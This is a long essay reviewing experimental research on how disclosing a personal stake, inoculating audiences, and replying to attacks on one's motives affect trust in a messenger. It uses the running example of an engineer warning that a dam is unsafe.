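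The spread may depend on how directly the disclosed fact bears on the listener's decision. Honesty may win votes for a candidate, but it doesn't make a past theft matter less to a bank or HIV matter less to a sexual partner. If this is right, the threshold for disclosing a stake is probably fairly high, because a stake bears directly on whether to believe the warning. This is a guess, because there are so few studies.

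Larger studies can't fill the gap unless they include a speaker who stays silent and isn't exposed. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues begin their article with the choice between confessing and hoping that no third party finds out, and they mention that crisis advisers find both options tempting. But their experiments left out silence, so $p^*$, the chance of exposure above which their fictional politician Brian should confess, depends on the trust score he would have had without the scandal. If that score was 5, confessing lowered it by 0.25 points to 4.75 and exposure lowered it by 1.24 to 3.76, so $p^*$ is 0.2. If it was 7, the losses were 2.25 and 3.24, and $p^*$ is about 0.7. Brian scores about one point higher by confessing than by being exposed in either case, but if his chance of exposure is 40%, he should confess if his original score was 5 and keep quiet if it was 7.

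### What listeners infer from silence

Some economists argue that silence should never work, an argument known as unravelling. Sanford Grossman and Milgrom each published a version in 1981. In Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, buyers assume that any information a salesman withholds is unfavourable to the product.

Suppose ten sellers have products of quality 1 to 10, and each can prove the quality at no cost. If buyers assume that a silent seller's product is average (5.5), the sellers with products of quality 6 and above will do better by proving it. Buyers can work this out, so they now expect silent sellers to have products of quality 1 to 5, which average 3. The sellers at 4 and 5 then prove their quality too. The average falls to 2, the seller at 3 does the same, and this continues until only the worst seller has any reason to stay silent. If the same reasoning holds for warnings,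 speakers with no stake would say so first, then those with small stakes, until listeners could assume that anyone who said nothing had a large stake.

The argument works only if listeners know that the speaker has something to report. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose tests of a product sometimes give no clear result. If a test shows low quality, the seller stays silent. Buyers can't tell this from an inconclusive test, so they think better of the product than they should. Writers always know who pays their salary, but silence can protect them in a similar way. Most people who write articles don't mention their interests, whether or not they have any, so readers can't tell a silent writer with a stake from one with nothing to disclose. Speakers without a stake also have less to gain by speaking up, because it is hard to prove that one has no ties to anybody.

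For silence to hurt a speaker, listeners must also infer that it hides something unfavourable. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which some participants sent information to others in a simple game. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders had left out, unless they got repeated feedback on their mistakes. Newspaper readers rarely get such feedback, so silence probably hurts a speaker less with the general public than with journalists or officials who have dealt with many interested parties.

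Silence worked less well in a trust game reported in *Natural and Strategic Generosity as Signals of Trustworthiness*. Players first chose whether to be generous or mean in sharing money, and other players later decided whether to trust them. Players put much more trust in those known to have been generous than in the rest. Trust did not differ significantly between players who admitted having been mean and those who gave no information. Silence apparently reduced trust about as much as confessing did, so players had little to gain or lose by confessing, and the threshold for disclosure was near zero.

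### Refusing to answer

Silence does most harm when someone has asked a direct question. *Hiding personal information reveals the worst* (John, Barasz and Norton, 2016) reports seven experiments showing that people harshly judge those who decline to reveal personal information. John and colleagues traced this to a loss of trust, which they found when the person had chosen to hide the information.

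In one test, people acting as employers chose between a job candidate who admitted to getting an F at school and one who declined to answer. The second candidate's grade couldn't have been worse than an F, yet 89% of the choices went to the candidate who admitted the F, according to PBS. Participants thought that both candidates had probably failed, but they had less trust in the one who declined to answer. This goes beyond unravelling, in which silence can at worst make people assume the worst fact, because participants also penalised the hiding. In the formula, $L_S$ was larger than $L_V$, so the candidate should have answered whatever the chance of exposure.

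Comparing two candidates side by side exaggerates small differences, since a slight preference shared by nearly everyone also produces a figure near 89%. The result also applies only when listeners know that the speaker refused to disclose something. A scientist who writes about a danger without mentioning her employer's shares hasn't visibly refused. If a reporter asked about her shares and she declined to comment, she would be in the same position as the silent candidate.

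People don't seem to expect this penalty. In another experiment, participants imagined that they had smoked marijuana and were filling out a job application that asked about drug use. Given the options "Yes" and "Choose not to answer", 71% chose not to answer, although participants in the employer's role were somewhat more interested in hiring someone who said yes. Fewer people hid the information when the experimenters told them to try to appear honest.

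### Speakers may overestimate the cost of disclosure

A speaker who uses the formula has to guess the losses, and people seem to guess badly. In *Let It Go*, Kardas, Kumar and Epley ran twelve experiments on people who revealed negative information about themselves or imagined doing so. In the first, 527 people read about a secret, such as stealing a roommate's food almost every night for a month or not telling family about unpaid credit card bills. Half imagined confessing the secret and half imagined hearing the confession. Those who imagined confessing expected a harsher judgment than those who imagined listening expected to give.

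Because imagined scenes can't show which side was mistaken, Kardas and colleagues also had people reveal real secrets, some to strangers in a laboratory and some to people they knew. These people also expected harsher judgment than they got. The researchers think this is because someone confessing thinks mainly about the bad fact, while the listener also notices the trust and vulnerability that a confession involves. When the researchers corrected people's expectations, more people were willing to confess.

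In the invented example, a speaker who expects to lose 0.9 points by disclosing, when the real loss is 0.6, will put the threshold at 0.6 instead of 0.4 and stay silent too often. But speakers may also overestimate the loss from exposure. If they overestimate both losses by half, the ratio doesn't change and they will still make the right choice. These experiments measured only expectations about revealing a secret, so they don't show which way speakers' decisions are biased overall.

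The result also may not carry over to public disclosures. A friend who hears a secret has a relationship to protect and can take the confession as a compliment. Newspaper readers don't have these reasons to be generous, and the speaker's critics would have a reason to judge the disclosure harshly.

### People who disclose that they used AI

Using AI to do one's work is usually neither a crime nor a scandal, but like a personal stake, it affects how people judge the work. In 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann at the University of Arizona found that disclosing AI use reduced trust in the person who disclosed it. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that students' trust fell by 16% when they learned that a professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when advertisements disclosed AI use,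 and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed it 20% less.

Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell even when the disclosure said that the person had used AI only for proofreading, or that a human had checked the result. They argue that people expect human effort in this kind of work, so disclosure makes the work seem less legitimate. In EGADE Business School's *I Use AI at Work — Should I Disclose It?*, they add that trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, and even when people already knew that AI was involved. A positive attitude to technology softened the effect, but familiarity with AI did not.

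Trust dropped further when someone else revealed the AI use, for example after running an AI detector, though Ober doesn't report by how much. The threshold $p^*$ must therefore lie between 0 and 1, but its value depends on the size of that drop. If disclosure lowers trust by 18% and exposure lowers it by 24%, $p^*$ is 0.75. If exposure lowers it by 36%, $p^*$ is 0.5.

In University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), Schilke and Reimann conclude that being upfront "may ultimately be a better policy", because being found out does the most damage. That follows only if discovery is likely enough. Ethics aside, a designer whose clients never check might well keep more trust by saying nothing. Schilke and Reimann come close to this point when they suggest that the threat of exposure can get people to comply with a workplace disclosure policy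 if the employer enforces it strictly with tools such as AI detectors. Enforcement works by raising $p$ above the threshold. Journalists and opponents who routinely look up a speaker's funding have the same effect on people who give public warnings.

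## Can an audience be prepared for attacks on a messenger's motives?

An audience can be prepared, at least if it already favours the messenger. When researchers in election studies warned voters of an attack on their candidate and answered a version of it in advance, the full attack swayed those voters less. The evidence is thinner for undecided or hostile listeners. The studies also concerned candidates, who face different accusations from people who raise an alarm.

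### How inoculation works

The psychologist William McGuire set out inoculation theory in the early 1960s. He began with beliefs that almost nobody in his society questioned, such as the belief that people should brush their teeth after every meal. People hold these beliefs confidently but have never had to defend them, so they have no arguments ready. McGuire compared such people to someone raised in a germ-free place, who seems healthy until the first infection.

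One remedy is a supportive message, which gives people more reasons for the belief. McGuire expected this to help less than a mild attack, because people who think a belief is safe see no need to learn how to defend it.

The warning in an inoculation message is meant to end this complacency. The message also refutes a weak attack, which gives listeners one counterargument. According to the theory, listeners also become motivated to think of more counterarguments, so they argue against a stronger attack instead of giving in to it.

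### Conceding a fact and contesting an inference

A speaker who steals thunder concedes a fact. A speaker who inoculates contests what critics will infer from it. Attacks on motives usually combine a fact (she has a financial interest) with an inference (so that is why she is worried). Suppose an engineer is warning a town that its dam is unsafe. She could say:

> My firm repairs dams, and we would probably bid for this job. You will hear that this is why I am worried. But the state's inspector, who gains nothing from the work, measured the same crack in March.

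Her opening sentence steals thunder, and the rest inoculates listeners by warning them of an attack and then refuting it. If she stopped after the opening sentence, listeners would know about her interest but would have to decide for themselves how much it matters. If she left that sentence out, a critic could still reveal that her firm repairs dams. If critics had made up the claim that her firm repairs dams, she would have nothing to concede and could only inoculate.

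Lawyers often treat stealing thunder and inoculation as the same thing. Stanchi notes that trial lawyers cite inoculation theory as scientific support for volunteering bad facts. According to Weimann-Saks (2013), in the Hebrew article *Immunity to the Persuasion Tactic "Stealing Thunder"*, Williams and colleagues also suggested that a lawyer who goes first can warn jurors about the coming evidence and so inoculate them against it. That may happen sometimes, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Dolnik and colleagues' mock jurors responded to a bare admission, which contains no answer to the attack.

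The quality of the answer matters more for inoculation. Stanchi concludes that lawyers generally do better to volunteer negative information and rebut it early, but that a lawyer with a weak rebuttal may do better to say nothing. The engineer has a good answer because the inspector's measurement doesn't depend on her honesty. If she could say only that money had not influenced her, her denial would be no stronger for coming before the attack.

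### Candidates under attack

Michael Pfau applied the theory to people as well as beliefs. For his doctoral dissertation, *Inoculation in Political Campaign Communication* (1987), interviewers approached potential voters during a United States Senate race in October 1986. They completed 341 treatment interviews, each with a follow-up, and 392 control interviews. The inoculation messages answered either the same attack that voters would later receive or a different one. The later attack concerned either a candidate's character or his positions. Pfau then measured attitudes toward the candidate, likelihood of voting for him, and several aspects of his credibility, including character and competence.

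Inoculation made supporters more resistant to the attacks. Pfau and Michael Burgoon published the study in 1988. Pfau and Henry Kenski followed it with a book on attacks in election campaigns, *Attack Politics* (1990).

Pfau expected attacks on character to do more harm than attacks on positions, because voters who explain their choices mostly mention personal qualities. He found the opposite, at least late in a campaign between well-known candidates. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who faces personal attacks, but those voters had had months to form an opinion of the candidates. Few people already have an opinion of a scientist or an employee who gives a public warning. In Barnes and colleagues' experiments, a conflict of interest was enough to wipe out support for a claim by an unknown scientist.

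Television debates are a harder test, because the opponent makes the attack in person. An and Pfau (2004), in *The Efficacy of Inoculation in Televised Political Debates*, found that participants who preferred one candidate resisted the other's attacks better if they had received an inoculation message. An's earlier dissertation, *Efficacy of inoculation strategies in promoting resistance to political attack messages*, focused on the candidates' credibility and found that inoculation also worked against attacks in political advertisements.

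In *Comparative Efficacy of Preventative Inoculation Treatments and Reactive Mortification*, Clementson (2026) compared inoculation before an attack with an apology afterwards. In two preregistered experiments, American voters saw a debate in which an opponent attacked a politician they supported. In the first, with 490 voters and scandals over sexism and higher education, inoculation alone and an apology alone worked best, about equally well. In the second, with 209 voters and scandals over public safety, inoculation alone worked best. Clementson's explanation is that suspicion of a cover-up lowers trust in the politician, which then lowers support.

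Nearly all this evidence concerns people who were already on the candidate's side. Pfau found that inoculation protected strong party supporters better than weak supporters, independents and people who had crossed party lines. An and Pfau studied participants who already had a preference, and Clementson's voters supported the politician under attack. This fits the theory, which explains how to protect an attitude that people already have. Inoculation may do little for a messenger the audience doesn't already trust.

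The communication scholar Josh Compton accepts this limit in his work on protecting an image in advance. Public relations advisers use strategies such as denial, or reminding people of one's good qualities, to repair a reputation after an attack. In *Image prepare*, Compton (2016) considers using the same strategies before an attack, along with the warning that inoculation adds. In an earlier version (2012), he assumes that the audience already has a positive view of the speaker. In *Image Prepare, Preemptive Image Repair, and Inoculation Theory*, he analyses the preface to a 1938 textbook on public speaking, which readers reach before the arguments that critics might attack. Because he analysed only the text, the example can't show whether the defence worked on anyone.

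*Inoculation theory revisited* (2025) questions this limit, reconsidering the comparison with vaccines to try to extend the theory to more cases. But until experiments on undecided audiences support a wider theory, someone addressing sceptics has better reason to disclose a stake than to inoculate. In Fennis and Stroebe's research, companies with bad reputations benefited from disclosing first, though that result is also fragile.

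### How large the effect is and how long it lasts

In *A Meta-analysis of Research on Inoculation Theory* (2010), John Banas and Stephen Rains combined the existing experiments. Inoculated people resisted later attacks better than people who received no message, by 0.43 standard deviations. About 62 times in 100, a randomly chosen inoculated person would hold a more favourable attitude after the attack than a randomly chosen person who had received no message. This effect is close in size to the benefit of stealing thunder in Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues' data.

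Inoculation also beat supportive messages, but by less, and the gap can be very small. Banas and Rains calculated that in a 1989 study by Easley, inoculation beat no message by 0.53 standard deviations but beat a supportive message by only 0.09. On those figures, the engineer could get most of the benefit by presenting more evidence about the dam, without mentioning her critics. *Testing predictions derived from inoculation theory* (Easley, Bearden and Teel, 1995), a later paper in a business journal, covered both inoculation and self-disclosure.

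Two other results complicate McGuire's account. Banas and Rains found no significant sign that people resisted better when the warning made them feel more threatened, although threat is supposed to motivate resistance. They also found that messages protected people about as well against arguments the messages hadn't answered as against those they had. The second result is useful for a messenger who can't predict exactly what critics will say.

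Protection was about the same whether the attack came immediately or after a moderate delay, but it weakened after two weeks. That would have been long enough for Jack Clark, whose essay David Sacks attacked the next day, but much too short for someone who gives a warning in spring and faces a hearing in autumn.

Reminders may help inoculation last. Faunalytics' *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer* describes studies of inoculation against misinformation by text, game and video. Thirty days after the text, people who had received a reminder still had some protection, but their advantage over people without one could have been due to chance. The same was true for the game. A reminder that refreshed people's memory of the video preserved its full effect for 30 days. Memory of the lesson was a better predictor than feeling threatened of whether the effect lasted, which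 again suggests that threat matters less than McGuire thought. A speaker who relies on inoculation should probably repeat the answer.

Most recent work of this kind concerns misinformation. *Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and van der Linden, 2026) describes how governments and other organisations have used inoculation against it on social media. The results of this work don't transfer easily to attacks on motives. A misleading video may use a trick that people can learn to recognise, such as a false choice between two options. But the statement that an engineer's firm would profit from a repair may be true, and listeners then have to decide how much it matters.

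### Does the warning spread the accusation?

Inoculation can introduce people to an accusation they would not otherwise have heard. If only 20 of the engineer's 100 listeners would have come across it on their own, she has told the other 80 about it. As with disclosure, whether inoculation is worthwhile depends on how likely listeners are to hear the attack anyway.

Refuting the accusation may not undo the damage. *Debunking*, a meta-analysis with 6,878 participants, found that false claims still had an effect of 0.75 to 1.06 standard deviations after a correction. The effect persisted more strongly when people had thought of their own reasons to believe the claim. People can easily do this with an accusation about motives, since anyone can imagine how a contract might influence an engineer.

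Those figures probably overstate the risk, though. Participants in such studies usually absorb a false claim before they learn that it is wrong, whereas an inoculated listener hears a mild version from a speaker who refutes it at once. The corrected claims were also false, while an engineer who discloses her contract concedes the true part of the accusation and disputes only the conclusion.

A speaker can also leave out the specific accusation. She might say that people who warn about dams often have their motives questioned, and then explain how anyone can check the crack. Banas and Rains's finding that protection extends to unmentioned arguments supports this approach. Clementson's results are less encouraging. He tested a broader inoculation meant to give "blanket protection", and it didn't work as well as the best of the simpler treatments.

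Stealing thunder may even limit how far an accusation spreads, because reporters have less to uncover. Weimann-Saks describes a study by Ondrus and Williams in which journalists judged a story about a politician who had failed to pass on money meant for needy children. They found it less interesting when the politician had revealed this himself than when a reporter had. She also reports that Wigley (2011) compared scandals involving Eliot Spitzer, David Paterson, Tiger Woods and David Letterman, and found that those who broke the news themselves received less coverage and kinder headlines. But the four cases also differ in many other ways. In another of Ondrus and Williams's studies, though, participants wrote longer articles when the politician had confessed, perhaps because a confession is unusual.

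### Better judgement or more distrust

A speaker who predicts that critics will attack her motives can end up attacking theirs, for example by calling them lobbyists who want to silence her. Compton (2017), in *Inoculation theory, image repair, image prepare, and character assassination*, argues that inoculation can serve as character assassination as well as protect against it. An inoculation message can openly attack someone's character, but even an ordinary one can do so indirectly, by leading people to think less of whoever makes the later attack.

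This is one side of a wider dispute about whether inoculation sharpens people's judgement or only spreads distrust. Suppose a group of listeners hears ten unfair attacks on a speaker and ten fair criticisms. These invented numbers show how many they might accept:

| Listeners | Unfair attacks accepted | Fair criticisms accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before inoculation | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| After, with better judgement | 3 | 8 | 5 |
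| After, with more distrust | 3 | 5 | 2 |

If inoculation halves the number of unfair attacks that succeed, listeners may have become better at telling fair criticism from unfair, or they may simply be dismissing more criticism of every kind. They have become better at telling the two apart only if the difference between how often fair and unfair criticism persuades them grows. An experiment that includes no fair criticism can't distinguish these outcomes. This is a serious gap in the election studies, which measured how well supporters resisted an opponent but not whether the opponent had a point. A campaign manager may be happy with either outcome, but someone who wants the public to judge a danger correctly shouldn't be, because listeners who dismiss all criticism will also dismiss critics who are right.

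Wording probably makes some difference. The engineer could say, "It's fair to ask whether my firm's business affects my judgement, and here is how to check." She would then be raising the question without insulting the people who ask it, and giving listeners a test that she could fail. But listeners may still think less of her critics, since according to Compton even conventional inoculation messages can lower people's opinion of the other side.

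Critics can use the same method. By telling the public that AI companies will keep inventing dangers to win favourable rules, they prepare listeners to dismiss the next warning before hearing the reasons for it. Listeners who have heard both sides' predictions may end up distrusting everybody, which helps whichever side opposes change.

### Audiences that know the tactic

People can also become resistant to stealing thunder. In Dolnik and colleagues' mock trial, one remark from the opposing lawyer was enough. Experience might have the same effect. Weimann-Saks cites Friestad and Wright's persuasion knowledge model (1994), which holds that consumers learn how advertisers try to influence them and use this knowledge to protect themselves. Someone who has spent years listening to lawyers should likewise know a good deal about their tactics.

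To test this, she sent about 300 questionnaires to retired Israeli judges and compared the 25 who gave complete answers with 103 other retired people. Everyone read a road accident case, borrowed from Dolnik and colleagues, in which either the defendant or the prosecution first revealed damaging information about the defendant. Participants then rated, among other things, his remorse and their sympathy for him, and she combined the ratings into a single score.

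Among the people who were not judges, this score averaged 7.00 when the defendant volunteered the information and 4.72 when the prosecution exposed it. When he volunteered it, 12.9% found him guilty, compared with 32.4% when he didn't. Volunteering it made no clear difference to a combined measure of how guilty he seemed and how long a sentence he deserved. Among the judges, it made no significant difference on any measure.

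The judges even convicted more often when the defendant volunteered the information than when the prosecution exposed it. The published percentages fit 11 guilty verdicts out of 14 in the first case and 6 out of 12 in the second, though with so few judges the difference could easily be chance. On these figures, judges also convicted more often than other people. The article's text says the reverse, but it seems to be wrong, because the other group's percentages, 32.4 and 12.9, could not have come from groups of 12 to 14 judges.

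The size of the benefit among the non-judges is another reason for caution. It is about 1.4 standard deviations, nearly three times what Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues found in a much larger sample. Also, only 32 of the non-judges read the volunteered version, while 70 read the exposed one. Random assignment with equal odds would almost never produce that split, so perhaps many people gave up on one version, and those who finished may have differed from those who didn't.

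Even if judges are immune to the tactic, familiarity with it may not be the reason. The judges were about ten years older on average than the comparison group, though Weimann-Saks adjusted for age, and they had long training in separating evidence about the offence from impressions of the defendant. Many told her that an admission of bad conduct neither added to a defendant's guilt nor reduced it, which is a reason to ignore the disclosure whoever makes it. A legislator or official who thinks this way would give a speaker no credit for disclosing a stake, but would not necessarily hold the stake against the speaker either.

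## What helps once the attack has been made?

The best reply to a motive attack is probably to admit the interest, deny that it produced the warning, and point to evidence that doesn't depend on the speaker. This advice combines several findings, and I know of no experiment that tests all three steps together. The case is clearer against apologizing, which can confirm the accusation, and against declining to comment, which leaves it standing.

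### Four ways to reply

Suppose the engineer who warned the town about its dam never mentioned that her firm repairs dams. At a public meeting, a council member says she is drumming up business. She could reply in four ways.

| Reply | What the engineer might say |
|---|---|
| Denial | "My firm's business has nothing to do with this." |
| Explanation | "We repair dams, which is how I knew where to look for a crack." |
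| Admission with a remedy | "I should have told you. My firm will not bid for the work." |
| Counterattack | "The council member has put off this repair for six years." |

William Benoit's image restoration theory, also called image repair, is one of two theories that dominate research on such replies, according to Kim, Avery and Lariscy (2011) in *Reputation Repair at the Expense of Providing Instructing and Adjusting Information*. It lists denial, evading responsibility, making the act seem less offensive, corrective action, and mortification (publicly accepting responsibility), and mainly recommends the last. But most of the supporting research consists of case studies, and Timothy Coombs complained that it mostly speculates about what organisations should do. *Repairing an organization's image in times of crises*, a meta-analysis, also treats when to use each strategy as an open question.

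Coombs's situational crisis communication theory recommends choosing a reply according to how much the public blames the organisation. An organisation that the public sees as a victim can deny responsibility, while one that could have prevented the crisis should accept responsibility, for example by apologising.

Ma and Zhan's *Effects of attributed responsibility and response strategies on organizational reputation* (2016) combined 35 studies of Coombs's theory. The more people blamed an organisation, the worse they thought of it (a correlation of −.54), though this correlation may be inflated, since people who dislike a company are probably quicker to blame it. Matching the reply to the level of blame had a weaker correlation with reputation, .23. That is equivalent to about half a standard deviation, roughly the benefit of going first in the larger experiments on stealing thunder. The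 benefit of matching also varied with the kind of crisis, the sample and the way researchers measured reputation. In *Reflections on a meta-analysis*, Coombs accepted that his theory has limits.

This theory does not fit attacks on motives well. If the council member is wrong about the engineer's reasons, the engineer is a victim and should deny the charge. If he is right, she has misled the town and should apologise. He is right about her firm but may be wrong about her reasons, so the theory seems to recommend both a denial and an apology.

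Kim, Avery and Lariscy also found, across 51 articles, that researchers concentrated on saving reputations and neglected the information that people need to protect themselves. The engineer could make the same mistake by spending the meeting defending her honesty and never getting back to the crack.

### Apology or denial?

*Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) reports the most useful experiments for someone facing a motive attack. It distinguishes failures of competence from failures of integrity, meaning failures to keep to principles that other people accept. Critics who attack a speaker's motives are alleging a failure of integrity, because they are accusing the speaker of misleading people for gain.

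In the first experiment, 200 students played a manager hiring a tax accountant and watched a video of an interview. The recruiter told the applicant that references at her last employer said she had understated a client's capital gains, either because she didn't know the tax code well or, in the other version, deliberately. The applicant either took responsibility, with an apology and a promise that it wouldn't happen again, or denied the charge and blamed office politics.

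Students rated a job applicant's integrity higher when she apologised for a mistake blamed on ignorance (5.32 out of 7) than when she denied it (4.27). When she was accused of deliberate cheating, they rated her integrity higher if she denied it (4.39) than if she apologised (2.73), and they were also more willing to hire her after a denial.

Kim and colleagues explain this by what people infer from a single act. Even competent accountants make mistakes, so admitting one does little damage to trust, and the promise to do better is believable. But people assume that honest accountants never cheat, so they judge someone dishonest after one admitted case. Later good behaviour does little to change this, since dishonest people also behave well when it suits them. This account fits the scientists who regained trust by admitting that a finding had failed, because a failed finding can be an honest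 mistake.

Neither a denial nor an apology fully restored trust. In a pilot study with 71 other students, the accusation of cheating cut the applicant's integrity rating from 5.11 to 2.14. Comparing these ratings with those in the main experiment suggests that a denial recovered about three-quarters of the loss and an apology about a fifth. The comparison is rough because the pilot used undergraduates, while most participants in the main experiment were business graduate students.

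A second experiment, with 444 students, added a state accountancy board's ruling on the charge. The table shows the ratings when the charge was deliberate cheating, with the first experiment in the top row for comparison.

| What students learned about the charge | Integrity, after apology | Integrity, after denial | Hiring, after apology | Hiring, after denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 2.73 | 4.39 | 3.57 | 4.45 |
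| She was guilty | 2.63 | 2.72 | 4.07 | 2.82 |
| She was innocent | 3.39 | 5.30 | 4.38 | 5.67 |

An innocent applicant's apology did her serious harm, even after the board cleared her. Kim and colleagues suggest that the mismatch between her apology and the board's finding looked suspicious. So the engineer shouldn't apologise for a motive she doesn't have, even if an apology might sound gracious.

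Kim and colleagues point out that lying made virtually no difference to the guilty applicant's ratings on most measures, and they suggest that managers should do more to reward honesty. Her integrity rating was indeed very low whether or not she lied. But lying lowered her hiring rating by 1.25 points, and hiring was the decision the students were there to make.

We can use the hiring figures to work out when a lie would pay. Let $q$ be the chance that proof of guilt comes out. A denial gains 0.88 points over an apology if nothing more emerges and loses 1.25 if proof does, so the two replies are equal when

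$$0.88(1-q) = 1.25q$$

which gives a $q$ of about 0.41. A guilty applicant with a smaller chance of being caught would do better to lie. This is not a recommendation, but it does help to explain why people who are caught out so often deny everything. The figure is also imprecise, because it combines two experiments with different participants.

Other research mostly agrees that denial works better than apology when someone's integrity is attacked. Kim and colleagues cite a 1988 study by Sigal and others, in which one candidate in a simulated debate accused the other of sexual or financial misconduct. The accused candidate won more votes by denying it than by apologising. Fuoli et al. found that denial also outperformed apology for companies. A researcher who studied real corporate crises said in ASU News' *When companies say 'sorry,' it doesn't always help their reputation* (2021) that an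 apology can make things worse because it admits guilt. His team compared companies' responses with media coverage over the following seven days. Companies choose their own responses, though, and those that apologise may have done something worse.

Saying nothing is also a poor choice. *Silence Speaks Volumes* (Ferrin, Kim and colleagues, 2007) tested replies that neither confirm nor deny a charge, in two laboratory studies with participants from two countries. If the charge is about integrity, such a reply has the same fault as an apology, because it doesn't dispute the speaker's guilt.

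None of this evidence isolates the effect of counterattack. The applicant mildly counterattacked by blaming office politics, so her denial may have worked partly by giving students a reason to doubt her accusers.

### When the charge is partly true

The tax accountant had either cheated or not, but a motive attack makes two claims, that a person has an interest and that the interest explains their position. The first may be true and the second false, so each needs its own reply.

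The engineer's firm does repair dams, and anyone can look this up. If she denies it, she will almost certainly be found out and end up like the guilty applicant who lied. But she can honestly deny that she invented the danger to win a contract, and an audit is unlikely to prove her wrong. The experiments therefore favour admitting that the firm repairs dams and denying that she invented the danger, without an apology that seems to admit both.

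The engineer's denial will probably be weaker than the applicant's, because students had only hearsay against the applicant, whereas the town knows that the engineer stands to gain. She also can't expect the boost that the applicant got from being found innocent, because no board can rule on her motives. She still needs the inspector's measurement to back her up.

She has also left herself open to a second charge, that she hid her firm's interest. An apology may help, depending on how people interpret the omission. Kim and colleagues' experiments always used the same incorrect tax return, and the best reply depended on whether people attributed the error to ignorance or dishonesty. People who see her omission as an oversight will hear "I should have told you" as an apology for a mistake, but if the council member persuades them that she concealed the interest, they will hear an admission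 of dishonesty. She can truthfully call it an oversight only if she didn't hide the interest on purpose.

Explanations may help even when the charge is true. Kim, Dirks and colleagues (2006), in *When More Blame is Better than Less*, compared apologies that took all the blame with ones that put some of it on circumstances. They concluded that a proven failure of integrity does so much damage that almost any mitigating reply may be worth trying, even one that people doubt. In WashU's *Asking forgiveness is not always as easy as saying 'I'm sorry'*, Dirks said that people assume someone who has acted immorally will do it again, so accepting full blame doesn't convince them. The problem is worse for a speaker who still has the interest that critics attacked.

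### Does it matter who broke the news?

The right reply also depends on whether the organisation spoke first. Claeys (2012), in *The Impact of the Content and Timing of Organizational Crisis Communication*, includes an experiment she published with Verolien Cauberghe on whether an organisation that breaks its own bad news still needs to apologise. In the experiment, 137 Dutch-speaking Belgians read about fraud at an invented computer hardware company. Either the company or the public prosecutor revealed the fraud, and the company then either gave only the facts or also apologised. Participants rated the company's credibility on a seven-point scale.

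| Who revealed the fraud | Facts only | Facts and an apology |
|---|---|---|
| The company | 3.29 | 3.41 |
| The public prosecutor | 2.58 | 3.41 |

The apology made almost no difference when the company had confessed first. After exposure, it raised the company's score by 0.83 points, to the level of a company that had confessed. This is encouraging for anyone who has missed the chance to speak first, but the evidence is thin. The difference between the apology's effects in the two cases narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = .056), and even the highest score was below the midpoint of the scale.

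Fraud is a failure of integrity, so the benefit of an apology here seems to contradict Kim and colleagues' findings. But Claeys and Cauberghe compared the apology with a bare statement of facts, which, like a refusal to comment, neither admits nor denies guilt. They did not test a denial. A denial would also have been riskier for a company under investigation by a prosecutor than for the applicant in Kim and colleagues' study, who faced gossip from an old employer.

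Nobody attacked the company after it confessed, either. In two further experiments, Claeys used eye tracking to study how people read bad publicity about a crisis. When the organisation had disclosed the crisis itself, participants paid less attention to the publicity, and it did less harm to the organisation's reputation. That is some evidence that disclosing first weakens the effect of later coverage, though a critic who calls the disclosure a manoeuvre is a harder test.

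Organisations also have to act on what they disclose. In *How to maximize the effectiveness of stealing thunder in crisis communication*, Kim and Lee (2021) first collected opinions from 286 Koreans, some of whom distrusted companies so much that they saw early disclosure as one more selfish tactic. They then ran an experiment with 426 Koreans, varying who revealed the crisis, whether the company communicated openly, and whether its follow-up was good or poor. People judged the company as more ethical when it disclosed the crisis first, but the gains in its credibility and in people's willingness to speak well of it depended on good follow-up.

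For the engineer, follow-up might mean that her firm stays out of the bidding. She can no longer be the first to reveal her firm's business, but critics rarely find everything at once. If her firm also advises a rival dam operator, she can still disclose that before the council member finds out.

### Clearing a scientist's name

An accused scientist's reputation can recover completely if someone else shows that the charge was false. In *Does Exonerating an Accused Researcher Restore the Researcher's Credibility?*, Greitemeyer and Sagioglou (2015) told some of 185 Americans recruited online that a psychologist's university wanted one of his articles retracted because of doubtful data. Part of that group then read that the accusation was wrong and the article would stand. On a scale from −5 to +5, attitudes toward him averaged −0.28 among people who read only the accusation, +1.85 among those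 who also read that he was innocent, and +1.63 among those who read no accusation.

Greitemeyer and Sagioglou had expected exoneration to restore only part of the man's standing. They suspected that the comparison in their first study had unfairly favored him, because the people who read no accusation hadn't read about his article either. A second study, with 358 people and an invented researcher, added a group who read about the article without any accusation, and exoneration again restored the researcher's standing. The article in the first study had in fact been retracted over invalid data, and participants were told this at the end.

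Corrections in politics have had less success. In three experiments, Thorson (2016), in *Belief Echoes*, found that negative political information kept shaping attitudes after people learned it was false, even when the correction came immediately. Coppock et al. (2023) tested real misinformation from the 2020 American election. On a 100-point scale, the misinformation raised false beliefs by 4.3 points and fact-checks lowered them by 10.5, but neither did much to people's feelings about politicians. Fact-checks therefore had little damage to those feelings to repair, whereas an unknown scientist may have more goodwill to regain.

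The exonerated psychologist had several advantages that someone accused of bad motives usually lacks. The correction reached the same readers within minutes, in bold type, and cleared him of everything. It also concerned a question of fact, which a committee could settle by checking data. These studies don't show whether a rebuttal could repair the damage a real consultancy does to belief in a claim. For the engineer, the closest thing to an exoneration would be a second inspection by someone not paid by her firm or the council. It could show that the dam is cracked, even if the town never agrees about why she spoke up.

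## How much should a disclosed interest count against a warning?

A disclosed interest should count heavily against a warning that listeners must take on trust, and much less against evidence they can check. Whether disclosure restores trust is a separate question, since an audience may believe a warning because it likes the speaker's candour, or ignore it because it dislikes the speaker's stake, whether or not the warning is sound.

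### When motives are relevant

Logic textbooks usually class a reply that attacks the speaker as a fallacy, the *argumentum ad hominem*. They call attacks on the speaker's motives circumstantial ad hominems. According to Scientific American, the philosopher Douglas Walton held that such attacks are usually fallacious but can be legitimate when the criticism bears on the point at issue.

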